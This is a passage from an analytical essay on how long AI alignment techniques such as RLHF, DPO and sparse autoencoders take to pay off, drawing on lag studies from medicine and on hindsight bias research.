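The third technique has no clear beginning and perhaps no payoff. It is a tool for examining a neural network rather than training one. A network represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, known as activations. Many of these numbers respond to several unrelated things, such as French text and legal terms, which makes them harder to interpret. One explanation is that the network represents more features than it has numbers by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of many numbers.

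A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to find those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to take in an activation x, turn it into a list of coefficients c, and rebuild x from them:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the table M is one direction, b is a list of learned adjustments, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

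‖x − x̂‖² + α · (c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of large or numerous coefficients, and α sets its strength.

A small example shows why the second term matters. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow on paper, and there are three features whose arrows have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The three arrows add up to zero, so an activation equal to twice the first arrow can be rebuilt with coefficients of 2, 0 and 0 or with 3, 1 and 1. The first set adds up to 2 and the second to 5, so the penalty favours the first, which attributes the activation to a single feature.

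Cunningham and colleagues tested the method on two small language models. To measure whether a feature made sense to people, they had GPT-4 describe it from texts in which it was active, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict where else it would be active. Among the first five features in one layer, the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. On average, their features scored better than those from older methods, though the advantage almost disappeared in the final layer. The reconstruction also lost information. Replacing one layer's activations with reconstructed ones raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

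The late start date is September 2023, when their paper appeared. The early date is 1997, because they describe their task as equivalent to sparse dictionary learning and cite a paper from that year by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, which proposed sparse coding as a strategy the visual cortex might use. In the 2010s, researchers applied similar ideas to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. The middle date is 2018. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, names sparse sentence representations from that year as an earlier precedent.

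Other dates are just as defensible. Cunningham and colleagues call their approach similar to that of Yun and colleagues, who applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model's layers in 2021. They also say a forum post by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge motivated their work. They cite the post as 2023, but *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) lists it as 2022. Sources also date their own paper differently. It first circulated in September 2023, but *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives October 2023, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite the conference version as 2024. Such differences hardly affect a lag counted from 1997, but an error of one month would change Constitutional AI's shortest lag by a third.

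#### Whether sparse autoencoders have paid off

In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model much larger than those in the 2023 study. If that were the payoff, the lag would be about 26 years counting from 1997 and 8 months counting from September 2023, a ratio of roughly 40. But this technical success does not by itself make a safe system cheaper to build. It would do so only if the features helped developers find or fix problems more cheaply than existing tools do.

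The evidence Lamsiyah and colleagues collected on this question is mostly discouraging. Sparse autoencoders are usually compared with probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on the original activations to detect something they have chosen in advance. Some studies found that sparse autoencoders beat probes, but in a 2025 study much of the apparent advantage disappeared once the researchers gave the probes an equally good way of combining information from the whole text. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known.

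A 2026 benchmark found a similar result for controlling a model's behaviour. It tested ways of making a model answer in a chosen language by editing its activations. A direction calculated from the original activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while one calculated with a sparse autoencoder, which has to be trained first, scored only 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

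It is also uncertain what the features mean. In several tests, sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored about as well on standard interpretability measures as those trained on real language models. A random network has learned nothing, so these scores are not good evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Editing a feature can also change a model's answer through a route the model does not otherwise use, so a successful edit does not necessarily show how the model normally produces that answer.

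In a 2024 experiment, researchers strengthened a model's features for refusing harmful requests, and its unrelated abilities got worse. Later methods make such edits only when a prompt seems to call for them, which avoids some of the damage but adds another component that has to work.

The best argument that sparse autoencoders pay off is that they might reveal problems nobody has thought of yet. A probe can detect only what its designer chose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features without anyone specifying what matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider sparse autoencoders most attractive when researchers can reuse those features for exploration or across many questions. Such discoveries could be valuable for safety, but their value is hard to express as a saving, and Lamsiyah and colleagues do not try to measure one in their survey. By the definition of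 payoff used for the other techniques, there is no good evidence that sparse autoencoders have paid off as of October 2026.

Their lag is already about 29 years if counted from 1997, 8 years from 2018 or 3 years from September 2023, and it is still growing. If they paid off this month, the longest lag would be about 9 times the shortest. If they paid off in September 2033, it would be less than 4 times the shortest, even though their origin would be just as uncertain.

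### Comparing the techniques

The table uses January 2022 as the payoff date for RLHF. The lags run from the early, middle and late start dates in turn.

| Technique | Start dates | Payoff date | Lags in years | Longest lag ÷ shortest | Years between early and late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Aug 2008, Sep 2011, Jun 2017 | Jan 2022 | 13.4, 10.3, 4.6 | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| Constitutional AI | May 2018, Jun 2022, Dec 2022 | Mar 2023 | 4.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 19 | 4.6 |
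| DPO | Jun 2007, Sep 2011, May 2023 | Dec 2023 | 16.5, 12.3, 0.6 | 28 | 15.9 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 1997, 2018, Sep 2023 | None by Oct 2026 | Over 28, about 8, over 3 | None yet | About 26 |

RLHF is typical in having several possible start dates, but its threefold ratio is the smallest of the three that can be calculated. Its origin is not necessarily the least disputed, because the ratio also depends on the time between the latest paper and the payoff. That time is the denominator, so the ratio is high when it is very short. Constitutional AI has a higher ratio than RLHF even though its start dates are closer together. An analyst comparing techniques should therefore also report the number of years between the start dates.

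Even that number is a poor measure of how clear an origin is. DPO's dates span almost 16 years, yet there is hardly any doubt about when it began, because its new part is a derivation. Anyone can check whether an earlier paper replaces the reward with an expression in terms of the policy. The older works supplied material for the derivation but did not contain it.

For sparse autoencoders, by contrast, the basic mathematical problem stayed the same from 1997 to 2023, while researchers used it first in a theory of vision, then on representations of words and sentences, and then on the internal layers of language models. Each new application took real work, but none created the method. The start date depends on how much the application matters to the analyst. Someone studying how long it takes to apply mathematical ideas to AI safety should choose 1997, while someone studying research on language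 models could choose 2021 or 2023.

RLHF and Constitutional AI fall between these extremes because both recombine older parts. Constitutional AI's use of written principles to produce training comparisons dates fairly clearly to December 2022, but its revision of answers is harder to date because similar methods already existed in 2021. RLHF is hard to date because its parts arrived one at a time over about a decade.

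However, a clear start date does not make a lag a better forecast. DPO went from paper to major open model in seven months because RLHF had already supplied the objective, the preference comparisons and developers who wanted a simpler procedure. A new derivation that improves an established method might spread as quickly. DPO's lag is the least disputed in the table, but a funder would learn very little from it when considering a concept with no established method behind it.

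## Published lag studies and fixed rules for choosing a start date

Four techniques are too few to show how long ideas usually take to produce results, so a funder might look for a published average. The computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross calculated one for AI in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay published by Edge. He looked at six of the most publicised advances of the previous thirty years and the main algorithm and dataset behind each. On average, the algorithm was about 18 years old at the time of the advance, and the dataset was less than three. He suggested that AI might have been short of good data rather than new algorithms.

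### Six AI advances and the age of their algorithms

In 1997, for example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Wissner-Gross dated Deep Blue's search method, NegaScout, to 14 years earlier and its collection of 700,000 grandmaster games to six years earlier.

An algorithm's age depends on which version the analyst dates. Wissner-Gross wrote that five of the six systems, all except Deep Blue, used "a variant of" an older algorithm, and he counted from the older algorithm. The table compares his figures, in years, with counts from a late variant that the system used and counts from an ancestor of the algorithm he dated.

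| Advance | Wissner-Gross's algorithm | Late variant | Older ancestor | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 (hidden Markov model) | 10 (unchanged) | 28 (Baum and Petrie, 1966) | 3 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 14 (NegaScout) | 9 (singular extensions, 1988) | 47 (Shannon's chess paper, 1950) | 6 |
| Google translation, 2005 | 17 (statistical translation) | 2 (phrase-based translation, 2003) | 56 (Weaver's memorandum, 1949) | 0 |
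| Watson wins at Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 (mixture of experts) | 1 (DeepQA, 2010) | 46 (Nilsson's committee machines, 1965) | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 (convolutional network) | 0 (Inception, 2014) | 34 (Fukushima's neocognitron, 1980) | 4 |
| DeepMind plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 (Q-learning) | 2 (deep Q-network, 2013) | 58 (Bellman's dynamic programming, 1957) | 2 |
| **Mean** | **18.2** | **4.0** | **44.8** | **2.7** |

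The late variants include singular extensions, which made Deep Blue look further ahead when one move was clearly better than the rest, and phrase-based translation, which handles groups of words instead of single ones. DeepQA was IBM's own design for proposing and scoring Watson's answers. Google introduced the Inception network design with GoogLeNet. The deep Q-network combined Q-learning with a deep network. The speech figure stays at 10 because Wissner-Gross did not name the system.

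Among the ancestors, Leonard Baum and Ted Petrie worked out the statistics of hidden Markov models. Claude Shannon described how a computer could choose chess moves by looking ahead, and Warren Weaver proposed treating translation as code-breaking. Nils Nilsson's committee machines combined the votes of several simple classifiers. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron was an early layered network for recognising patterns, and Richard Bellman developed the equation that Q-learning is based on.

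The average lag is 4 years with one set of dates and about 45 with the other. Other analysts would make different substitutions, and someone who wanted a long lag could trace chess search back to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games.

Wissner-Gross's comparison with datasets has a related problem, which is clearest for Watson, the question-answering system. He dated its algorithm by first publication but its data by the newest version. Watson's documents, which included Wikipedia, were last updated one year before its win, so he counted a lag of one year. Counting from Wikipedia's opening in 2001 makes that lag 10 years and raises the dataset average from 2.7 to 4.2 years. If he had dated all the algorithms by a late version too, their average would have been 4.0 years, and most of the gap between algorithms and data would have disappeared.

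The late variants are not better start dates, because a team that designs a variant for its own project will always have a short lag. Datasets made for a project have the same problem. Google gathered its translation text in the year it succeeded, so the lag of zero is weak evidence that a lack of text had held translation back. ImageNet, the set of labelled pictures behind GoogLeNet, is better evidence because researchers outside Google built it. For RLHF, we would learn very little from the age of the data, because a developer usually collects comparisons for the model it is training.

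Wissner-Gross also guessed that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long compositions and pass standard exams within a few years, if they had the right data. Machines now do both, but they use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, after his essay. Analysts will count this against him if they consider the transformer a new algorithm, and in his favour if they consider it another variant of the neural network.

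### Seventeen years in medicine

Medical researchers have studied lags for much longer, partly because funders use them to value research. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) cites a British estimate that research on heart disease and related conditions returned 9 percent a year in better health, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate would have been 13 percent with a lag of 10 years and 6 percent with a lag of 25.

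Seventeen years is the figure that people usually quote for the time research takes to reach patients. Morris and colleagues found 23 papers that measured lags in health research, but few were comparable. Three separate estimates did agree on 17 years, though each concerned a different stretch of the process:

- Balas and Boren added up other people's figures for successive steps between original research and use in practice. According to Morris and colleagues, one of those figures was really a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for it raises the total to as much as 23.
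- Grant and colleagues began with five advances in the care of newborn babies and followed citations back through four generations of papers. This took them back 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for each of the other three.
- Wratschko measured from the discovery of a drug to its sale. The average was 12 years, and 17 was the upper limit.

So the same number was a sum in one study, an average in another and a maximum in the third. The abstract of *Technology Transfer From Biomedical Research to Clinical Practice* uses it for another interval, from clinical trials to practice.

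Morris and colleagues suspected that the agreement might come from poor records. Citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which makes very long lags hard to measure and could push different averages towards the same value. If they are right, the three matching results don't count as independent confirmations. An analyst willing to go further back can find much longer lags. One study in their review gave a lag of 306 years for the electrocardiogram, close to the 360 years that RLHF would have taken if it began with the *Port-Royal Logic*.

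Limiting the comparison to drugs makes the end dates more consistent, but not the start dates. The Office of Health Economics' *Literature review on time lags in areas relevant to the private sector* (2015) compared nine studies of drug development, and nearly all measured the lag to a point at or near the decision to license the drug, which regulators record. The start dates varied much more. The average lag was 8.1 years from the first clinical trials, 9.5 from the patent application, 12.5 from the start of laboratory and animal testing, and 24.4 from the discovery that made the drug possible. The reviewers thought researchers tended to choose start dates that were easy to find in public databases.

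Drugs have a licence date, which AI techniques lack, but even that date does not completely settle when the payoff came. In 11 European countries, patients waited a further 88 to 392 days on average before they could get a newly authorised drug.

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to make start dates more consistent. They traced seven medical interventions from discovery to the start of widespread use in Britain. They defined discovery as the moment when someone had identified a clear intervention and chosen it for testing. The blood-pressure drug amlodipine took 23 years and cognitive behavioural therapy for depression took 49. They still called the choice of start point "to some extent arbitrary".

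Their smoking case gives three time lags for the same effort to reduce smoking, and a funder could draw very different lessons from them. Britain banned television advertising of tobacco 26 years after the first evidence linking smoking with ill health, and brought in a wider advertising ban after 54 years. Widespread smoking bans came 39 years after the first evidence on passive smoking.

Hanney and colleagues also recommended keeping the word "lag" for avoidable delays and calling the whole period "time elapsed". One of their cases was screening men for aneurysms, dangerous swellings of the main artery in the abdomen. Screening leads some men to have risky surgery for a swelling that would never have burst, so researchers needed a large trial to check whether screening did more good than harm. The years spent on the trial were part of making screening safe. Time spent testing an alignment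 technique before release could be just as useful, and a funder who treats all the time elapsed as waste might try to cut that testing.

### A vaccine in 17 months or 17 years

In June 2020 some of the same researchers asked, in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020), whether a COVID-19 vaccine could be ready in 17 months instead of 17 years. They described how quickly the work had gone since a Chinese team published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Moderna was testing a vaccine on people two months later. Seventeen months from January would have meant June 2021, but Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after the sequence was published.

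That figure leaves out earlier research on related viruses. Sarah Gilbert's team at Oxford had already been working on a vaccine for MERS, a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, and Shibo Jiang had been trying to develop coronavirus vaccines since 2003. Hanney and colleagues acknowledged that Gilbert's research began well before 2020 and called the starting point "always problematic".

| Start | Time to December 2020 |
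|---|---|
| Publication of the virus's sequence, January 2020 | Under 11 months |
| Identification of MERS, 2012 | About 8 years |
| Jiang's first work on coronavirus vaccines, 2003 | About 17 years |

The last figure matches medicine's usual 17 years by coincidence, and the vaccines that people received did not necessarily derive from Jiang's work. But the table shows how a record-breaking project can look ordinary once the analyst includes the research it built on.

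Earlier research does not explain all of the speed. One Australian laboratory took about two months to reach a stage of animal testing that normally takes one to two years to reach. Hanney and colleagues credited the speed to extra money, work on several stages at once, a greater willingness to take risks, and better procedures. They also credited a factor missing from their 2015 list: technology that developers could adapt quickly to a new disease. Some teams already had a vaccine platform, a reusable base to which they could add genetic material from the new virus.

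A government preparing for another coronavirus could reasonably plan on a lag of months. If the next disease came from a virus family nobody had studied, the lag measured from 2003 would be a better guide. The lag for RLHF can similarly be divided into waiting time and development time, and the 11-month figure covers only development.

### Markers along the process

Fixed rules can make start dates harder to manipulate, provided the analyst picks the rule before calculating a lag. But the rules researchers have tried still leave room for judgement, and applying each one to RLHF would require different evidence.

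An analyst can list the events that techniques of a given kind normally go through, date each one, and report the time between consecutive events instead of choosing a single start date. People who disagree about a technique's origin can still agree on most of the intervals.

Hanney and colleagues used this approach for their seven interventions in 2015. They collected nearly 200 possible markers, cut them to about 130 and ended up with 11, including the start of data collection, the main publication, regulatory approval and first routine use. They wanted markers that had a clear date, helped explain the lag and could be looked up. Some dates came from unexpected sources, such as a patent court case for the animal testing of the schizophrenia drug olanzapine.

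Hanney and colleagues also needed a rule for stages that overlap. In the aneurysm case, researchers began a community study in 1984 and reported it in 1991, but the first large trial started in 1989. Hanney and colleagues therefore counted only the five years before the trial as the community study stage. If they had counted all seven, two years would have appeared in both stages, and the stages would have added up to more than the total lag.

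For RLHF, the dates of the main works give this sequence:

| Marker | Date | Time since the previous marker |
|---|---|---|
| People train an agent through a learned model of their reward | August 2008 | |
| Researchers learn a score from comparisons | September 2011 | 3 years 1 month |
| People's comparisons train deep networks | June 2017 | 5 years 9 months |
| OpenAI applies the method to a language model | September 2019 | 2 years 3 months |
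| Readers prefer its summaries to those people wrote | September 2020 | 1 year |
| OpenAI makes InstructGPT models the default | January 2022 | 1 year 4 months |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 10 months |

A funder can find the row that matches a new idea and add up the intervals below it, without deciding whether TAMER was the true beginning of RLHF. If the idea already works with deep networks but nobody has tried it on a language model, the comparable period for RLHF is June 2017 to January 2022, or 4 years and 7 months.

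She still has to decide which markers to list. The ones above suit RLHF but are useless for sparse autoencoders, which don't learn from comparisons. To compare techniques, she needs more general markers, such as the first written proposal, the first working system, the first test on real users, the first product and the first measured saving. RLHF has a reasonable date for most of these, but people still disagree about the last.

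Events can also happen out of order. With RLHF, a product trained only by imitation came before one trained with the full method, so "first product" could mean either release. Hanney and colleagues had similar trouble with early treatment for schizophrenia, which became national policy before anyone had published a review of the research. *A protocol for retrospective translational science case studies of health interventions* allows for timelines that run in parallel or go backwards, and recommends adding a written account of what happened and why. That is sensible, but it makes cases harder to compare by numbers alone.

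The method also takes a lot of work. Hanney and colleagues said that even seven cases took considerable resources and that some might still be incomplete. AI companies would have to disclose more, including when they started work on each technique and how they trained the models they released, before anyone could do the same for many techniques.

### A start date from the growth of publications

A computer can find a start date from the number of papers on a subject. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, did this for new drugs. For each drug, they identified the biological target it acts on, such as a particular protein, and counted papers about that target year by year. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of the running total:

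log N = log L / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of papers published by time t, L is the number at which the total will eventually level off, r sets how fast the field grows, and t₀ is the middle of the growth period. The start, which they call the initiation point, is where growth on this logarithmic scale speeds up most sharply. A later established point is where it slows down most sharply. Both follow from the fitted curve:

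initiation = t₀ − 1.317 / r

established = t₀ + 1.317 / r

Suppose a field will level off at 10,000 papers, with t₀ at 2020 and r at 0.439. The initiation point is 2017, when the field has 7 papers, and the established point is 2023, when it has about 1,430. The method therefore dates a field's start to when it begins to grow quickly, which may be later than its first paper.

McNamee and colleagues studied 138 drugs that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2014, and could fit acceptable curves for 102. The median initiation point was 1974, and the median time from initiation to approval was 36 years. None of the drugs won approval before its target reached the established point. But they studied only approved drugs rather than following promising discoveries forward, so they could not tell how many drugs had failed because the science was immature.

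Their fitted start dates were on average 12 years earlier than the key papers that another team had picked by hand for many of the same drugs. For example, a 2012 drug for cystic fibrosis acts on a protein that researchers discovered in the 1980s, but its fitted start is 1976, around the time of early research into how the disease is inherited. Replacing expert judgement with a fitted curve changed what counted as the start and made the lag longer.

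*Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* gives an even wider range of lags for one set of cancer drugs. Approval came an average of 41 years after the initiation point, but only 9 years after the established point. Clinical trials and regulatory review together took 7 years. The 41-year figure will matter to a funder who wants to speed up basic research, and the 7-year figure to a company with a drug ready to test.

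To use the method for RLHF, an analyst would need a database that covers computer science conferences and preprints, and suitable search terms. A search for "reinforcement learning from human feedback" would miss much of the early work, since neither TAMER nor the 2011 papers used the name. Adding "preference" and "human reward" would bring in those papers, but also many on shopping habits or psychology. McNamee and colleagues exclude early papers separated from the rest by years with no publications, because old records are patchy. This rule could remove TAMER if the search found nothing else from the years around 2008.

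RLHF may also be too young for a reliable curve, because nobody knows how many papers the field will eventually produce. In the example above, the field had 7 papers in 2017 and 1,430 in 2023. If it levels off at a million papers instead of 10,000, the start date on the curve through the same two points moves about a year and a half later, to mid-2018. The established point moves almost four years, from 2023 to late 2026. So an analyst could get a fairly stable start date for a field that is still growing, but should be careful about calling the field established.

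Choosing a curve also takes judgement. McNamee and colleagues tried several and chose one that fitted their data slightly less well than another, because its start dates more often matched the breakthroughs that experts had picked out in historical reviews. This is a reasonable check, but it means the method isn't independent of expert histories. For RLHF, an analyst might favour a curve that starts in 2017 if she checked it against Lambert's textbook, or one that starts in 2011 if she used the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues.

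### Peaks in the works a field cites

Another rule comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, and uses the works that a field cites. Marx, Bornmann and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy* to find the older works that matter most to current research. The term "spectroscopy" is a loose comparison with physics, where peaks in a spectrum show which colours of light a material absorbs or reflects.

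The analyst first collects papers on a subject and extracts every reference in them. She then counts the references to works from each year and compares each count with the median for the five years centered on it. Finally, she looks up which works caused the peaks. Suppose papers on RLHF contained 40 references to works from 2009, 45 from 2010, 120 from 2011, 60 from 2012 and 55 from 2013. The median is 55, so the count for 2011 is 65 above it, and the analyst would check whether the Paris and German papers account for the peak.

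Marx and colleagues tried the method on 23,443 papers about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that physicists isolated in 2004. The clearest early peaks came from work on graphite oxide published in 1859–60, 1898 and 1958, and from a theoretical paper by Philip Wallace in 1947. A separate review of graphene's history had picked out the same works.

But the peaks did not show that the early works had led to the discovery. The papers announcing the discovery cited nothing older than 1981, and the discoverers did not discuss its history until three years later. Citations of Wallace's paper rose soon after 2004, while citations of the graphite oxide papers rose about two years later, when chemists took an interest. Marx and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had rediscovered real precursors or had gone looking for a history after the discovery. They concluded that experts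 have to examine each work behind a peak.

The initial choice of papers is just as important. *Revolutions in science* (2022) calls it the most important step and warns that including too many papers on the edge of a subject leads to mistakes about its roots. For RLHF, papers about training chatbots would probably point to 2017, while papers about preference-based reinforcement learning would give more weight to 2011. An analyst who already preferred one of these dates could choose papers that support it.

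A peak in 2017 would need especially careful checking. Christiano and colleagues published their paper that year, but the first papers on the transformer and on proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, also came out in 2017. Many papers on RLHF cite all three. The other two could produce a large peak even if few papers on RLHF cited Christiano and colleagues.

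The main candidates for RLHF's origin are also all rather recent for this method. Peaks are sharpest for the distant past, where a single work can account for most of the citations to its publication year. Recent works each make up a smaller share because many more papers are published, so Marx and colleagues stopped their graphene chart at 1990 and their solar cell chart at 1970. The method might well pick out Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula more clearly than TAMER from 2008, although the formula alone was not RLHF.

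Citations can also hide an origin when researchers credit a later author who cited the original work. Marx and colleagues call this the palimpsestic syndrome, Merton's term, after parchment that scribes erased and reused. If later RLHF papers cited only the 2017 paper and not the Paris group's 2011 work behind it, their references would peak in 2017, however much the technique owed to the earlier work.

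## Hindsight bias in tracing ideas backwards

Whichever rule an analyst uses to date RLHF, she already knows that the technique succeeded, and this can change how she reads the early papers. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate three forms of it, and each can affect a history of RLHF:

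- Memory distortion means misremembering one's own forecast. A researcher who gave RLHF a modest chance in 2017 might now recall having been confident, so interviews are a poor source for what people expected.
- Inevitability is the belief that the outcome had to happen. A historian who holds it will see the early papers as steps towards ChatGPT.
- Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted the outcome. It leads people to ask why nobody backed the idea in 2008, as if its value had been plain.

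### Experiments on known outcomes

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reported the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the ending. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the information in the account. The table gives the average estimates, in percent, for groups of 20.

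| Ending | Students who knew no ending | Students who believed this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurka victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Only one of the war's endings could have happened, yet the figures in the last column add up to 171 percent. Fischhoff found the same pattern in other cases, including a near-riot in Atlanta. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an ending had happened gave it a higher probability than students who knew no ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

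The ending also changed which facts students thought important. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7 on average, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11.

Trying to ignore the ending barely helped. When Fischhoff asked new students to answer as if they did not know it, the average effect was still 9.2 points. He asked others to guess how students who hadn't been told the ending had answered, which is close to a historian's job of guessing what other people expected, and the effect was 8.7 points.

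In a related study, students estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

Hindsight bias is real but modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 measurements from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If judgements follow a bell curve, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher predictability rating than about 65 percent of people who don't know it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had reviewed 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. For groups of equal size, that correlation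 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the 2004 estimate.

Guilbault and colleagues also found larger hindsight bias for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events or case histories. The overall average effect may therefore overstate the bias in judgements about a technique's history.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 study of 890 people that found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025. These three attempts are weaker evidence than the 95 studies in the meta-analysis, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone shows the bias in every setting.

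### Judging whether an invention was obvious

American patent law is a closer parallel to dating an idea. An inventor can get a patent only for something that would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The person judging obviousness usually knows the invention already and has to imagine not knowing it.

Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006) reported the first experimental demonstration of hindsight bias in patent law. Mandel gave mock jurors fictitious inventions and told only some of them the inventor's solution, according to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006). Jurors who did not know the solution were substantially more likely to judge it non-obvious. Mandel found a larger effect than researchers had reported for other legal judgements.

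Jurors who knew the invention and called it obvious were also more confident than jurors who did not know it. Warnings based on real jury instructions did not reduce the bias, and groups of jurors did no better than individuals. According to the blog, judges were as prone to the bias as jurors, and patent examiners were slightly less prone, by 0.2 standard deviations. Those two conclusions rest partly on other studies.

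Mandel's question resembles asking whether a skilled researcher could have built RLHF from a 2008 paper without further invention. In both cases, someone who knows the solution has to judge how much of it an earlier expert would have seen. But Mandel's jurors were laypeople judging made-up cases, while historians of RLHF know the field and can spend months with the documents. Mandel did not test how people date ideas, so his results make hindsight bias likely in histories of RLHF but do not measure it there.

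### How hindsight produces a precursor

In 2008, TAMER was one of many ways to teach an agent. Knox and Stone compared it with systems that took advice from people, including one that accepted ordinary English within a single domain. They also discussed systems that copied a person's demonstrations or inferred a reward from them, and clicker training, an animal-training method that researchers had adapted for robotic and simulated dogs. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning from a predefined reward, several kinds of learning from an expert's behaviour, and direct searches for a good policy.

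A historian who knows that InstructGPT used comparisons and a reward model will search earlier work for those features and find TAMER and the Paris paper. If developers had stopped at imitating good responses, as OpenAI did with the models it deployed in January 2022, the historian would look for research on demonstrations instead. The historian would then see Knox and Stone's TAMER paper as one of the alternatives that lost, even though its content would be the same.

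Some sentences in Knox and Stone's 2008 paper now seem more important than they did at the time. Knox and Stone thought an ideal agent "would blend elements of several of them", meaning the methods they had reviewed. This was a general remark that also covered advice and clicker training, but today it looks like a forecast of InstructGPT, which combined demonstrations with human judgements. They also wrote that when agents serve people, the right behaviour sometimes depends on the particular person's preferences. A reader looking for early alignment research could easily make too much of that sentence, as Fischhoff's students did with the officers' caution.

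Other parts of the TAMER paper are easy to overlook because they have no counterpart in InstructGPT. For example, Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improved, so they wanted a learner that gave more weight to recent feedback. An analyst who checks TAMER only against a list of InstructGPT's parts will miss this.

Historians have long objected to choosing ancestors this way. Fischhoff quotes R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". In the 1960s Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and historian of science, similarly criticized the idea of a precursor. Calling someone a precursor assumes that he travelled part of a road that someone else later finished. Canguilhem argued that historians must first show that both people were on the same road. Otherwise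 they separate a thinker from the problems and concepts of his own time and make him part of a history he didn't belong to.

This objection is stronger against TAMER than against the Paris group's work. Christiano and colleagues said that they were following the approach of the Paris group's later papers, which is evidence of influence. The link between TAMER and RLHF is mainly a resemblance. An analyst can still call TAMER a precursor in that sense, but the resemblance doesn't justify describing RLHF as 14 years of progress from TAMER to ChatGPT.

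Such a history is convincing partly because it is a good story. Roese and Vohs report that the better a story explains an outcome, the more inevitable the outcome seems. They also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can see many causes and many possible outcomes when looking ahead, but settle on one outcome and few causes when looking back. A history that runs from TAMER through Paris to OpenAI leaves out the growth of language models, which ChatGPT depended on.

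### Longer lags and easier-looking ideas

Hindsight can distort a forecast in two opposite ways. It can lead an analyst to accept a 2008 paper as the origin of RLHF, which lengthens the lag to January 2022 from 4.6 years to 13.4 and makes new ideas seem slow to pay off. It can also make RLHF look obvious, so that she underestimates the work and luck it needed and expects new ideas to succeed easily. These errors don't cancel out, because one concerns how long success took and the other how likely it was.

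Fischhoff's results give a rough idea of how large the error about likelihood could be. On average, telling people that an outcome had happened about doubled the odds they gave it. Suppose a fair observer in 2008 would have given TAMER's approach a 10 percent chance of leading to a widely used technique (an invented figure). Doubling the odds from 1:9 to 2:9 raises that chance to 18 percent. A funder who applied 18 percent to similar ideas today would expect one success from every five or six ideas instead of every ten, and might back too few of them. The error could be larger for a less likely idea, since Fischhoff found that reports of improbable outcomes had the greatest effect.

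A funder can also make both errors at once. She might date RLHF to TAMER in 2008, decide that its value was already obvious, and conclude that the field wasted nine years before Christiano and colleagues took it up. She would then plan to avoid such a delay and expect an idea at TAMER's stage to pay off in four or five years. But researchers in 2008 had no reason to prefer TAMER to other ideas, and the deep networks it would have needed for harder tasks were not ready. Roese and Vohs describe a similar mistake by managers who blame employees for failing to predict what the managers know only in hindsight.

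### What the authors expected

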